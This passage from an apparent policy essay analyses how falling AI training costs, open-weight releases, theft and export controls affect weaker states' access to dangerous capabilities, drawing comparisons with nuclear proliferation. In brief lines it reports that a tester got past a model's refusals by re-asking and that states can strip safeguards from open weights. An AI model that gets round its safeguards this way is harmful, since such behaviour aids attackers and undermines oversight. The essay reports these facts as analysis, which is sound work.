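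The third assumption is that actors have only the AI systems they train themselves. This is the least realistic assumption for a weaker state, which can also rent, download or steal them. Correcting the first two assumptions makes the leader's advantage larger than the model implies, but correcting this one can make it much smaller.

The leader's advantage also shrinks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget adds little and anyone can catch up. A dangerous skill might have a ceiling too. If one model can design a virus that would kill most of the people it infects, a better model adds little to the threat. Some dangerous abilities may also be cheap to develop from the start. The protein model AlphaFold took about a thousandth as much computing as GPT-3, and similar tools could help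 someone design a biological weapon.

In contests, however, a small advantage can matter a great deal. The best model for finding software flaws may find them before the second-best does, which gives defenders a chance to repair them. *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, by Heim and Pilz, uses the term *critical period* for the time between the leader's discovery of a capability and its spread to poorer groups. Governments can use this period to prepare, but preparation works only where defence is feasible. Heim and Pilz doubt that defence is feasible in biology, where even a superior model may not find a cure for what a weaker one has designed.

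### How long a smaller budget has to wait

If training a certain model costs *C* today and the cost falls by a factor *r* each year, then after *t* years it costs *C*/*r*ᵗ. A budget *B* is enough once *C*/*r*ᵗ has fallen to *B*, which takes

t = ln(C/B) / ln(r) years.

The table gives the wait for a model that costs $100 million today.

| Yearly fall in cost (*r*) | Budget of $10 million | Budget of $1 million | Budget of $100,000 |
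|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 16 | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 60 | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

Because the wait depends on the logarithm of a state's budget, being poor matters less than one might expect. At *r* = 3, a state with a tenth of its neighbour's budget waits about two years longer than the neighbour, whatever the neighbour's budget is.

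The formula applies to a fixed model, but the frontier keeps moving. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the cost of OpenAI's best model rose by a factor of about 2.8 a year. If frontier costs kept rising at that rate while the cost of a fixed ability fell by a factor of 3 a year, each year's frontier model would take about 11 months longer to fit a given budget than the previous year's. A state that never raised its budget would eventually get every capability, but it would fall further behind each year. At *r* = 60, the extra wait would be only three months.

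### Why the estimates of progress disagree

The published estimates of *r* cover almost the whole range in the table. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which makes *r* a little under 3. The confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, which puts *r* between about 1.8 and 5.3 a year. In December 2025, Epoch AI published a higher estimate of about 6, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation, published one of between 16 and 60. All of these estimates cover only algorithms, so cheaper hardware would lower costs further.

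The estimates probably disagree partly because they measure ability differently. Ho and colleagues measured how well models from 2012 to 2023 predict the next word of a text. Newer estimates rely more on tests of mathematics, coding and reasoning, where models have improved quickly since developers began training them specifically to reason. A new method can greatly improve a model's score on a mathematics exam while barely improving its ability to predict the next word of a Wikipedia article.

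Estimates of progress also depend on whether they measure the leader or a follower. A developer at the frontier has to discover how to reach a new level of capability, while a follower can use better data, published methods and the outputs of the leader's model. If distillation lets the follower train with less compute, an estimate based on that training run will count the reduction in compute as algorithmic progress, even though the follower needed the leader's expensive model to achieve it.

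The data are also thin and uneven. Epoch AI's list includes two models from July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B, released 16 days later. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 100 times as much computing to train, yet it scored 147.4 to Qwen3's 145.8, with margins of error that mostly overlap. The gap in computing reflects differences in how the developers trained the models and the uncertainty of Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, which it describes as speculative, rather than progress over time. When a trend is fitted to a few dozen such models, leaving out a few can change *r* substantially.

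A rate of 3 is the safer assumption for a state that has to train its own model with ordinary skill. The estimates from 16 to 60 may fairly describe the best followers, which have good engineers and can learn from the leader's models. A sanctioned state with few chips and specialists should not expect to improve as fast as Alibaba.

### The lag of open-weight models

Most weaker states will not train their own models, so the more useful number for them is how long they wait for somebody to publish a model of a given ability. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of three months, or 7 points on its index. The 2026 lag is four months, or 8 points. Epoch AI compares those 8 points with the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so a lag in months is a rougher measure than it looks.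 The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave a range of four to eight months, based on other organisations' data.

The average lag across many skills is a poor guide to the lag on any one of them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test of whether models can follow photos of half-built IKEA furniture, on which open-weight models were about seven months behind. Public tests may also make open-weight models look better than they are, since developers can train on similar questions.

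Hacking skill matters to whether weaker states can follow the leader. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a weakness in a website or breaking a cipher, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models from four months before it. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model from five months before it. AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network without help. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier when new.

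AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The result covers only cyber skills. AISI regards the network attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it had fewer of them, and the simulated networks had no defenders.

The gap may not keep shrinking. AISI's comparison used American models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in hacking that the institute had measured. AISI warned that open-weight models might not repeat those advances on the same schedule. By October, Epoch AI estimated the gap in cyber skills at six to seven months. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 on exploiting 41 flaws in the Chrome browser. According to The Decoder, K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models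 and failed at the hardest levels.

The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible explanation. If a closed model refuses to write dangerous code for ordinary customers, a developer who trains another model on its answers will have few examples of that skill to use. The safeguards would then also make the closed model's dangerous abilities harder to copy, which would help keep them scarce. But this is only a hypothesis, and a developer could still teach its model to hack by other means.

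Even a seven-month lag is much shorter than the four years that a state with a $1 million budget would have to wait, at *r* = 3, before it could afford to train a $100 million model. Weaker states therefore get good models quickly mostly because developers publish them. If Z.ai, Moonshot and the others stopped, these states would keep the models they had, but to get anything newer they would have to rent it, steal it or wait for training costs to fall.

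Developers have begun to delay releasing model weights a little. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, for two weeks while selected security companies tested it. That is long enough to fix a few flaws and warn some customers, but it barely delays a hostile government's access to the model.

### What comes with the free model

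Users of an open-weight model get its abilities with little protection against misuse. SaferAI, a French non-profit that assesses AI risks, tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking tasks, and the model refused none of them. CAISI, a government tester, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models. V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks set by AISI, another government tester, but AISI got round this by asking again.

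GLM-5.2 was somewhat harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models in CAISI's tests. But this matters little for a state that runs the model on its own machines, because the state can remove the safeguards.

People disagree about whether free models help attackers or defenders more. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, who argues that a system which stops one attack can then stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks this is overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, but a hospital cannot. Papadatos's argument is stronger for hospitals, many of which take months to install an existing fix. Delangue's is more persuasive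 for large technology companies, which have the staff to use a new model as quickly as an attacker does.

### The cost of running it

A free model still needs hardware. Irregular, a security company, ran its own copy of GLM-5.2 for the tests in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, which gives the model's size as 750 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would need six of Nvidia's H200 chips, which hold 141 gigabytes each. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need about 20. Running a model also takes some extra memory, though users can compress the weights at some loss of quality.

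A server with eight of these chips costs several hundred thousand dollars. That would deter many criminals, but even a poor defence ministry could easily afford it, provided that somebody will sell it the chips. The expense becomes serious when a state wants to run thousands of copies of a model at once, for example to search every computer network in a neighbouring country for weaknesses. Newer models can also be smaller. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, less than half as many as GLM-5.2, and was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index in October. Its weights would fit on three H200s.

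The price of a token is also a poor measure of what a job costs. If a token costs *q*, an attempt uses *n* tokens and a fraction *s* of attempts succeed, then the average cost of a success is

q × n / s.

If a new model's tokens cost a tenth as much, but it needs four times as many per attempt and succeeds half as often, the cost per success falls by only a fifth.

AISI's prices show that the saving from using a cheaper model can be smaller or larger per task than per token. V4-Pro was about 71 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 per token, but only about 45 times cheaper per task, at $0.28 against $12.50. GLM-5.2 was less than twice as cheap as Opus 4.6 per token, but about two and a half times cheaper per task, at $6.12 against $15.17. These savings are large, but AISI compared each pair only on tasks that both models solved every time, so the figures leave out the hardest tasks, which a cheap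 model may fail however many attempts it gets.

Running costs are highest for those hard tasks. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists the growing cost of running frontier models among the changes that could affect the balance between attackers and defenders. A developer can often improve a model's results by letting it work longer, so an actor with the same weights but a hundredth of the chips will get less out of the model. The leader therefore keeps some of its advantage even after its model has spread.

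### Does falling cost lead to proliferation?

The writer Felix Choussat made the spread claim most directly in November 2025, when he argued that dangerous AI will proliferate by default. He compares AI to cryptography, which the American government nearly monopolised while encryption required special machines or expensive mainframes. The monopoly collapsed once personal computers could run strong encryption and the internet could carry the software across borders. Choussat thinks this turned out well because encryption mostly protects people. He expects AI to spread the same way, but to be far more useful for attack.

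His example is an AI that matches human scientists and could therefore advise someone on making a biological weapon. Using an earlier estimate, he assumes training it with present methods would take 10³⁵ calculations, billions of times as many as GPT-4 took. He also assumes the effective computing a dollar buys roughly triples each year, until physical limits slow this growth around 2040. On these assumptions, a leading company could afford to train such a model in the early 2030s, and the cost would fall to a few million dollars by the end of that decade.

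Choussat's rate of decline is conservative compared with the later estimates. The 10³⁵ figure is much less certain. It comes from extrapolating how hard it would be to tell a model's scientific papers from a human's, and Choussat himself treats it as an upper limit, since human scientists learn their trade without reading billions of papers. If the true number is much lower, everything in his example happens sooner. But writing a convincing paper about a virus is different from growing one, and the example barely covers the laboratory skills and materials that a weapon would need.

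He then argues that theft could also spread these models. As training gets cheaper, more companies can make dangerous models, many of them with worse security than the leading laboratories, and a thief has to succeed against only one. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within a week somebody had posted them online. This part of the argument is stronger than the worked example because it doesn't depend on any particular rate of progress. Through theft, a state could obtain a dangerous model well before it could afford to train one.

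Choussat accepts that the leaders will discover dangerous capabilities first, and thinks this gives governments time to act. He doubts that secrecy and chip controls can do more than extend that time, since other countries will eventually build their own chips and rediscover the methods. Stopping the spread permanently would require countries to enforce limits on one another.

One reader objected that Choussat had left out how the leading country could use its own AI. With a much more capable system, it could strengthen its defences or sabotage other countries' attempts to build one, so proliferation might not be the default. Choussat replied that by "default" he meant what happens without much government intervention, and that sabotaging foreign AI projects would be a huge intervention. The reader hoped that the United States and China would agree to keep dangerous AI to themselves, though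 he thought it unlikely for now and worried about so much power in so few hands. Choussat was more hopeful about an agreement, but unsure whether officials would understand the danger in time.

Choussat's answer saves his argument by limiting it to what happens if governments do nothing. Few people would dispute that a cheap, easily copied technology spreads under that condition, but governments are already intervening on chips. The objection also applies much better to superintelligence than to the models of 2026, which nobody has used to shut down a foreign AI programme. For present models, the evidence supports Choussat on cost, since a state can usually get last year's capabilities for the price of the hardware. His cost figures don't show whether a state will want those capabilities enough to pay even that.

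## When does a lower cost bring more states in?

A government that can afford an AI capability may still not buy it. The government may have little use for it, no staff who could run it, or an ally that already provides it. Choussat's forecast leaves out these possibilities, since he estimates when a dangerous model will become affordable and then assumes that buyers will appear.

### Comparing value with cost

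In a framework published by RAND, an American research organisation, in August 2026, Sytsma starts with each actor comparing what a capability is worth to it with what it would cost to acquire. As the cost falls, more actors find the capability worth having. A group of governments trying to keep it scarce may tolerate some of these new owners, but it has to stop the others, and their number grows every year. Controls can therefore weaken even if the policy stays the same. In the summary, Sytsma writes that such controls fail only when three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them, but does not name the three.

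The following example is an illustration and does not come from RAND. Five states value the same capability at $10 billion, $3 billion, $1 billion, $300 million and $100 million. It costs $5 billion today, and the cost falls threefold each year, which is close to the lower estimates for training a model. A state that values the capability at *V* billion dollars acquires it once the cost has fallen to *V*, which takes

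t = ln(5/V) / ln 3 years.

The table gives these times and shows how two kinds of control would change them. One doubles the cost at every date, and the other adds a fixed $500 million.

| Value to the state | No control | Cost doubled | Fixed $500 million added |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | At once | At once | At once |
| $3 billion | 0.5 years | 1.1 years | 0.6 years |
| $1 billion | 1.5 years | 2.1 years | 2.1 years |
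| $300 million | 2.6 years | 3.2 years | Never |
| $100 million | 3.6 years | 4.2 years | Never |

Without controls, yearly counts would show one owner at the start, two after a year and all five after four years.

Doubling the cost delays each of the four poorer states by ln 2/ln 3, or about 0.63 years. The richest would still pay $10 billion, so it doesn't wait. The delay is the same whether a state values the capability at $3 billion or $100 million. To keep the poorest state out for ten years, a control would have to multiply the cost by about 1,200. Controls cause shorter delays when progress is faster. If the cost fell 16-fold a year, as some estimates for algorithms suggest, doubling it would delay these states by only three months.

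The fixed cost, by contrast, doesn't shrink as chips and algorithms improve. It barely delays the second state but shuts out the last two for good. Such a cost is harder to identify in practice. Sytsma recommends concentrating on the inputs that turn an AI capability into a harm, because these may stay scarce after the models are widely available. For a biological weapon, they would include a laboratory and people who can safely grow the pathogen. The threat of sanctions or retaliation could also act as a fixed cost, at least for a state with something left to lose. A cyberattack needs much less besides the model, so a fixed cost is harder to impose on it.

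The number of owners also affects the cost of enforcement. If the controlling governments in the example tolerate the two states that value the capability most, they have nobody to stop in the first year but three states by the fourth. Watching those three separately would cost about three times as much as watching one. If the few companies that make custom DNA had to screen their customers, the cost would be about the same however many states wanted a pathogen. Sytsma favours this kind of enforcement because its cost grows slowly as the number of would-be owners rises.

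A control can also fail because the cost it raises is small compared with the benefit. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures against distillation are unlikely, by themselves, to change the incentive to copy. If a developer can save tens of millions of dollars in training by buying another model's answers for less than one million, tripling the price of those answers won't deter it.

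Cost also affects which channel buyers use. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) presents a formal model in which users move between channels that governments can monitor and channels they can't, depending on the cost of each. A control may push users towards the monitored channel, push them away from it, or have very little effect. Suppose a ministry can rent an American model for $10 million a year or run a Chinese open-weight model for $15 million. If new licensing rules raise the cost of renting to $20 million, the ministry will probably download the Chinese model, and the United States will no longer be able to see what the ministry does or cut it off. A rule that raised the cost of chips instead would make the Chinese model more expensive to run, and might keep the ministry renting the American one.

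These models assume that a government knows roughly what a capability is worth to it. Arquilla and Davis (1994), in *Modeling Decisionmaking of Potential Proliferators as Part of Developing Counterproliferation Strategies*, allowed for governments that overlook or misjudge options because of their leaders' psychology and the way their organisations work. Such mistakes seem especially likely with AI. A defence minister can count the tanks a budget would buy, but has little idea how many more networks a hacking unit could get into with a better model. Some governments will therefore buy too early because a rival has impressed them, and others will buy late because no senior official understands what the technology can do.

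### What a state needs besides money

Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argues that to adopt a new way of fighting, a state needs both the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change its recruiting, training or operations to suit it. He calls this *adoption-capacity theory*. On this theory, a cheap innovation that fits into existing organisations should spread widely, and an expensive, disruptive one should spread to very few states.

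Aircraft carriers were expensive and disruptive. The Soviet Union had the money but failed to master carrier warfare after decades of trying. According to a review of the book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, most naval powers responded to American carriers by giving up the contest, siding with the United States, or buying submarines and anti-ship missiles to use against the carriers. This matters for the spread claim because states can respond to a powerful new technology in many ways without adopting it.

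Suicide bombing, by contrast, costs very little money. Al-Qaeda adopted it, while the Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland and the Basque group ETA did not. Horowitz attributes the difference to how the groups were organised. The older groups had succeeded with other methods and had several layers of people who could block a change. His critics, writing in H-Diplo/ISSF, object that he measures a group's flexibility by its age, and think its size would be a better measure. If scholars can't agree on how to measure flexibility in groups that have already made their choice, they will struggle to predict which governments have it now. Whichever measure is better, low cost alone was clearly not enough to make every armed group adopt the tactic.

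Horowitz applied the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine because it has many uses, and how much reorganisation it requires depends on the use. The Pentagon's Project Maven used AI to go through drone footage, which threatened nobody's career and was fairly easy to introduce. But the US military declined to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on a carrier by itself, and Horowitz thinks bureaucratic resistance was the reason. Swarms of cheap drones would be harder still to introduce in an air force led mostly by former fighter pilots.

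A weaker state that already employs hackers could give them a better model within weeks, and they would do the same job more successfully. The same is true of the police officers who monitor dissidents and the officials who write propaganda. Rebuilding an army around AI would take years, so adoption-capacity theory predicts slow change in how most countries fight wars. It gives much less reason to expect slow change in hacking and surveillance, which worry people most and need the least reorganisation.

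Weaker forces may sometimes even adapt faster because they have less invested in their existing ways of fighting. Britain invented the aircraft carrier, but its navy was the world's best at fighting with battleships and at first used carriers mainly to spot targets for them. The United States and Japan had less invested in battleships and realized that carrier planes could do the attacking. A small air force with few pilots and no prospect of buying modern jets might adopt drones more readily than the US Air Force.

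In the same article, Horowitz distinguished between making an AI system, which needs expensive hardware, and copying one, which is as easy as copying other software. He expected that if the hardware stayed too expensive for most countries, AI would spread only deliberately, through trade, agreements between governments or espionage. The hardware for frontier models has stayed that expensive, but capable models have spread anyway because Chinese developers give them away. Horowitz noted that open-source software could speed up the spread of AI, but he could hardly have expected companies to publish models that cost many millions of dollars to train. He also thought that companies in Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore might lead or follow closely, but so far none of these countries has produced a rival to the best American and Chinese models.

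Training their own models has turned out to be the hardest route for countries other than the great powers. In RAND's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security* (2026), Matan Chorev, who directs RAND's research on global risks, says that no emerging power has all the chips, computing, capital, talent and energy that a frontier model needs. He expects the gap between these countries and the great powers to grow. A country with plenty of one input, such as cheap gas for power stations, would still have to buy the others.

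### Skills and institutions

Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about the spread of *general-purpose technologies*, such as electricity and computers, which many industries can use. He argues that countries gain power by using them throughout the economy, which takes decades and depends on training many ordinary engineers. Germany led the world in chemicals before the First World War, but the United States overtook both Germany and Britain in productivity because it had trained more mechanical engineers, who spread new machinery across industries. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s but did not become the leading economy, because American universities were training far more people who could put computers to use.

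In *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, Lisa Klaassen and Broderick McDonald draw on Ding to argue that wide use of AI matters more than having the best model. If so, a weaker state loses little by using a model that is six months old, provided it has people who can put the model to work. Many weaker states have too few of these people, and they are also short of money, not only for the model. NYU DRI's *The AI Race Will Be Won in the Market* finds that capital is the main constraint in many markets, so suppliers gain an advantage by offering loans and help with installation along with the AI. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that the debate about access to closed models distracts from human capacity, infrastructure and the software that people build around a model.

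Even the leading country may have trouble turning discoveries made with AI into military and economic strength. Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) argues that these discoveries will quickly reach America's rivals, and that the US government lacks the institutions to make use of them before then. A poorer government with fewer engineers would find that harder.

But Ding's argument is about national economies, while the spread claim is mostly about dangerous uses. A country needs tens of thousands of trained people to reorganise its factories around AI, but perhaps only a few dozen to break into a neighbour's power grid. North Korea has trained some very good hackers even though its economy is small and isolated. Ding gives good reason to doubt that cheap AI will make weak states rich or turn them into great powers, but much less reason to doubt that it will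 make some of them more dangerous.

For each route by which a state can get AI, the theories predict roughly the following.

| Route | Sytsma: value against cost | Horowitz: money and organisation | Ding: skills and institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a frontier model | A few rich states, and more later for any fixed capability | Very few, as it needs both a fortune and a large research organisation | Hardly any outside countries with many specialists, and wide use matters more anyway |
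| Run published weights | Many states soon after release, limited mainly by the cost of hardware | Quick for hacking and surveillance, slow for new ways of fighting | Copies spread quickly, while economic benefits follow the supply of engineers |
| Rent access | Almost any state the supplier accepts, unless it fears being cut off | The easiest way to start, though military use still needs reorganisation | The best choice for most economies, if staff know how to use it |
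| Steal a model | States that value a closed model highly and cannot rent it | States with a skilled intelligence service, which need little other reform | Little effect on the wider economy |

The predictions differ most when a model's weights are published. If only cost matters, almost every government should have powerful AI soon. On Horowitz's or Ding's account, almost every government could have a copy while very few do much with it.

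### Would weaker states rush?

A state should count as "rushing" to get AI only if it accepts extra expense or risk to have the capability sooner. It might pay a smuggler's price for chips, for example, or risk retaliation for a theft. A government that downloads a free model the day after its release gets it quickly, but it isn't rushing, because it has given up nothing to get the model sooner.

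Some weak states have good reason to pay the cost. A state that can't match its rival's air force might be able to damage the rival's banks or power stations, so a cheap way into foreign networks could be worth more to it than to a stronger country with many other weapons. Cheap drones may offer a similar advantage, since Horowitz thinks large numbers of them could overwhelm the expensive ships and aircraft that strong states rely on. The advantage would be smaller if the stronger country also had better AI and used it to protect itself, as it normally would.

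Rivalry between neighbours could also set off a rush of purchases. In the five-state example, the state that values the capability at $1 billion gets it after about a year and a half. Suppose the $300 million state is its neighbour, feels threatened, and now values the capability at $900 million. It will then buy about five weeks after its neighbour instead of 13 months after. One purchase could prompt the next in this way, and states would buy in quick succession even though the price was falling no faster than before.

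But a state that wants AI and can afford it often does better by waiting. Suppose a capability costs $300 million today, its price falls by two-thirds each year, and it would bring the state $100 million of benefit in each of the next five years. Ignoring interest, the state gains $200 million if it buys now ($500 million of benefit minus the $300 million price). If it waits a year, it gets $400 million of benefit for $100 million, a gain of $300 million. If it waits two years, the gain drops to about $267 million. The state therefore does best by buying in a year, even though the capability is already worth more than it costs.

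In general, if the current cost is *C*, the cost falls by a factor *r* each year, and a year's use is worth *b*, waiting another year pays when

C × (1 − 1/r) > b.

The left side is what the state saves by waiting, and the right side is what it gives up. The faster the price falls, the more reason a state has to wait. A government should buy at once if it expects a war within months, which makes *b* very large, or if its rival is about to arm. Most governments want AI to process tax returns or watch a quiet border, and a year's delay does them little harm.

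When weights are published, a state waits for a release rather than a lower price. 80,000 Hours puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the American ones. If a year's use of the capability is worth $100 million, waiting that long costs about $54 million. That is much less than the cost of trying to train an equivalent model, and few weaker states could train one in that time.

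This works only while developers keep publishing their models. The Chinese export rules proposed in October 2026 would cover most of the country's best models, including any trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations or ranked in the world's top ten on certain measures. The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* explains that open-weight models would get "automatic licensing", so developers would need a licence but should get it quickly. The government could later slow or refuse approval. ChinaTalk counts 14 outright prohibitions among the 40 technologies that Beijing proposes to add to its list, so the government is willing to forbid some exports.

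A careful government could respond by downloading and storing each new model as it appears. That costs almost nothing, while the chips to run the model are expensive and will be cheaper next year. So even a government with no immediate plans to use a model has a reason to collect the weights now, and outsiders could learn little from a large number of downloads about how many governments intend to use the models.

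Renting is usually cheaper than owning and gives the customer a newer model, but a government can cut off access. The US order of June 2026 came only three days after the launch of Claude Fable 5, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. A developer may also restrict access. Leicht points out that serving a frontier model takes a lot of scarce computing power, unlike selling another copy of ordinary software, so a developer that runs short may have to cut back service to some customers, and foreign ones would be an obvious choice.

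How much the risk of a cutoff should worry a government depends on what it uses AI for. Suppose renting costs $5 million a year and running its own model costs $30 million. If a sudden cutoff would do $200 million of damage to hospitals and tax collection, the extra $25 million is worth paying if the chance of a cutoff is above 12.5 percent a year. If the government only uses AI to translate documents and a cutoff would cost it $10 million, it should rent even if it is certain to be cut off. China's proposed rules leave rented access to Chinese models unrestricted, which The Indian Express interprets as a way to keep foreign users dependent.

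A state can also leave the problem to an ally, as many have with nuclear weapons. For a small ally, a warning from London or Washington about a flaw in its power grid might be more useful than a model its own officials could barely operate. A state could also spend its money on the basic defences that RUSI thinks the debate neglects, such as proper login controls and resistance to phishing. These would protect it against hackers whether or not they use AI.

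Sanctioned states have fewer of these choices. American companies won't knowingly sell to North Korea, and China might help but would presumably want some control over how its help was used. This makes theft and smuggling more attractive to such states than to Brazil or Kenya, which can rent a model openly. If there is a rush, it would probably come mainly from the few states that are hostile, under threat and unable to buy openly, while most weaker states rent what they need or wait.

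Blacklisting doesn't always stop a buyer. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, all on the Pentagon's list of companies with likely military ties. This was legal because the restrictions on the parent companies didn't cover AI rented through a subsidiary. A sanctioned government could try this with a front company, and would then have less reason to steal AI.

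### "When, not whether"

If costs keep falling, controls may only postpone the spread of AI. The Office of Technology Assessment made a similar argument about weapons of mass destruction in *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994). It told the US Congress that export controls could not completely block the spread of these weapons, but could buy time by making them harder and more expensive to develop.

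Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, raise the same possibility for controls on chips. They point to the falling cost of a given ability, and add that developers may learn to spread the work over many small data centres that are hard to find. Controls might then influence "not whether but *when*" a capability becomes available, and to whom. They list this among their open research questions and ask how far it is correct, though people often repeat it as a finding.

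A lower cost most clearly brings more states in when the capability is fixed and keeps its value, as in the five-state example with the doubled cost. Published weights shorten the delay further. Sastry and colleagues compare chips with uranium, which governments have tracked fairly successfully for decades, but find no nuclear equivalent to the release of a model's weights. A country that downloads a model can skip the hard part, training, whereas a country that obtains a bomb design still has to enrich the uranium, which is the hard part of building a bomb.

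Controls can also hasten their own failure. Chinese companies that can't buy American chips have more reason to design their own and to find methods that need fewer of them. Sastry and colleagues warn that this could eventually produce a supply chain with no American involvement. In the example, a control that doubled the cost today would end up achieving nothing if it also made the cost fall faster for long enough.

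The slogan is too strong in two cases, though. If the cost doesn't fall, it can keep a state out permanently. The slogan can also fail when a capability loses value with time. For example, a model that finds software flaws is worth less once people have repaired the flaws it can find. Suppose that in the five-state example the capability's value to every state halves each year. The poorest state then enters after about 9.6 years instead of 3.6, and doubling the cost delays it by another 1.7 years instead of 0.63. If the value fell as fast as the cost, the four poorer states would never buy the capability. A control that only delays states may be enough to prevent the harm, if defenders use that time to make the capability useless.

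Weaker states may not use AI even when it is cheap. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* models a bank and an attacker both searching the bank's software for flaws. Giving the bank early access to an AI model lets it repair some flaws before the attacker starts, but how hard it works depends on how much of the damage it would have to pay for. The attacker hurries if it expects the bank to repair the flaws soon. A hostile state in the attacker's position would therefore have a reason to rush regardless of the price of AI, and that reason would be strongest just after a new model came out, when the fewest people had installed the repairs.

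## Did weaker states rush to get earlier weapons?

Nuclear weapons, armed drones and hacking all gave weaker states a possible way to threaten stronger ones, but they spread very differently, and cost explains only part of the difference. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, about 80 years after the first test. Armed drones reached 18 new countries in nine years. North Korea and Iran, both under heavy sanctions, built hacking forces that have stolen from banks and wiped the networks of large companies.

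### The nuclear forecasts of the 1960s

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, a reporter asked President Kennedy whether he still hoped for a nuclear test ban treaty. Kennedy replied that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy 1963, *The President's News Conference*). He said a president in the 1970s might face "15 or 20 or 25 nations" with the bomb.

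By 1975, six or seven states had nuclear weapons, depending on whether one counts India, which had tested a device in 1974 and called it peaceful. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) lists nine today: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. South Africa also built six bombs but later dismantled them.

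Kennedy was describing what might happen "unless we are successful", so the lower number doesn't prove him wrong. But forecasts like his relied heavily on counting the countries that could build a bomb. American estimates from around 1960 put the cost of a programme making one or two small weapons a year at $140 million to $180 million up to its first test, or very roughly $1.5 billion to $2 billion in today's money. Eight countries besides France had the money and industry for such a programme, but most of them never built a bomb.

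### Cheap knowledge and expensive material

Secrecy about bomb design didn't hold weaker states back for long. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began the Nth Country Experiment, which asked a few physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public information. David Dobson and Robert Selden, who did most of the work, rejected the simplest design as too easy. They chose an implosion design, in which carefully shaped explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium. When they needed an experimental result, they described the experiment on paper, and the laboratory's experts told them what would have happened. By 1967 they had a design that the experts considered credible.

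But Dobson and Selden had no plutonium. To build a bomb, a state must either make plutonium in a reactor and separate it from the spent fuel, or enrich uranium, which takes thousands of precisely made centrifuges. The wartime Manhattan Project spent about nine-tenths of its money producing plutonium and enriched uranium. A student can now find far more about bomb design than Dobson and Selden could, but the material is still hard to make.

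Fissile material is also hard to make in secret. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) explains that enrichment and plutonium separation need large buildings or give off traces that inspectors can detect, while a small laboratory may be enough to assemble the weapon. Inspectors have therefore concentrated on the material.

### Why capable states held back

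Allison and Herzog count about ten advanced countries that know how to produce nuclear material from start to finish but have not built a weapon. Their restraint needs a different explanation. Scott Sagan's *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996) describes three motives for building the bomb: security against a threat, the domestic interests of groups such as scientists and generals, and the wish for status. A capable state may hold back because these motives are weak or because the same concerns favor not building one.

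An alliance weakens the security motive for building nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan could rely on American weapons, and the United States could threaten to withdraw its protection from allies that wanted their own. It used this kind of pressure to stop South Korea's programme in the 1970s and Taiwan's in the 1980s. Sweden had no such alliance, but its armed forces came to prefer spending the money on aircraft and ships, and many members of the governing party opposed the bomb. The desire for status can also lead a state either to seek nuclear weapons or to give them up. Sagan argues that France saw the bomb in 1960 as a mark of a great power, while Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory in the 1990s partly to be accepted as a respectable new state.

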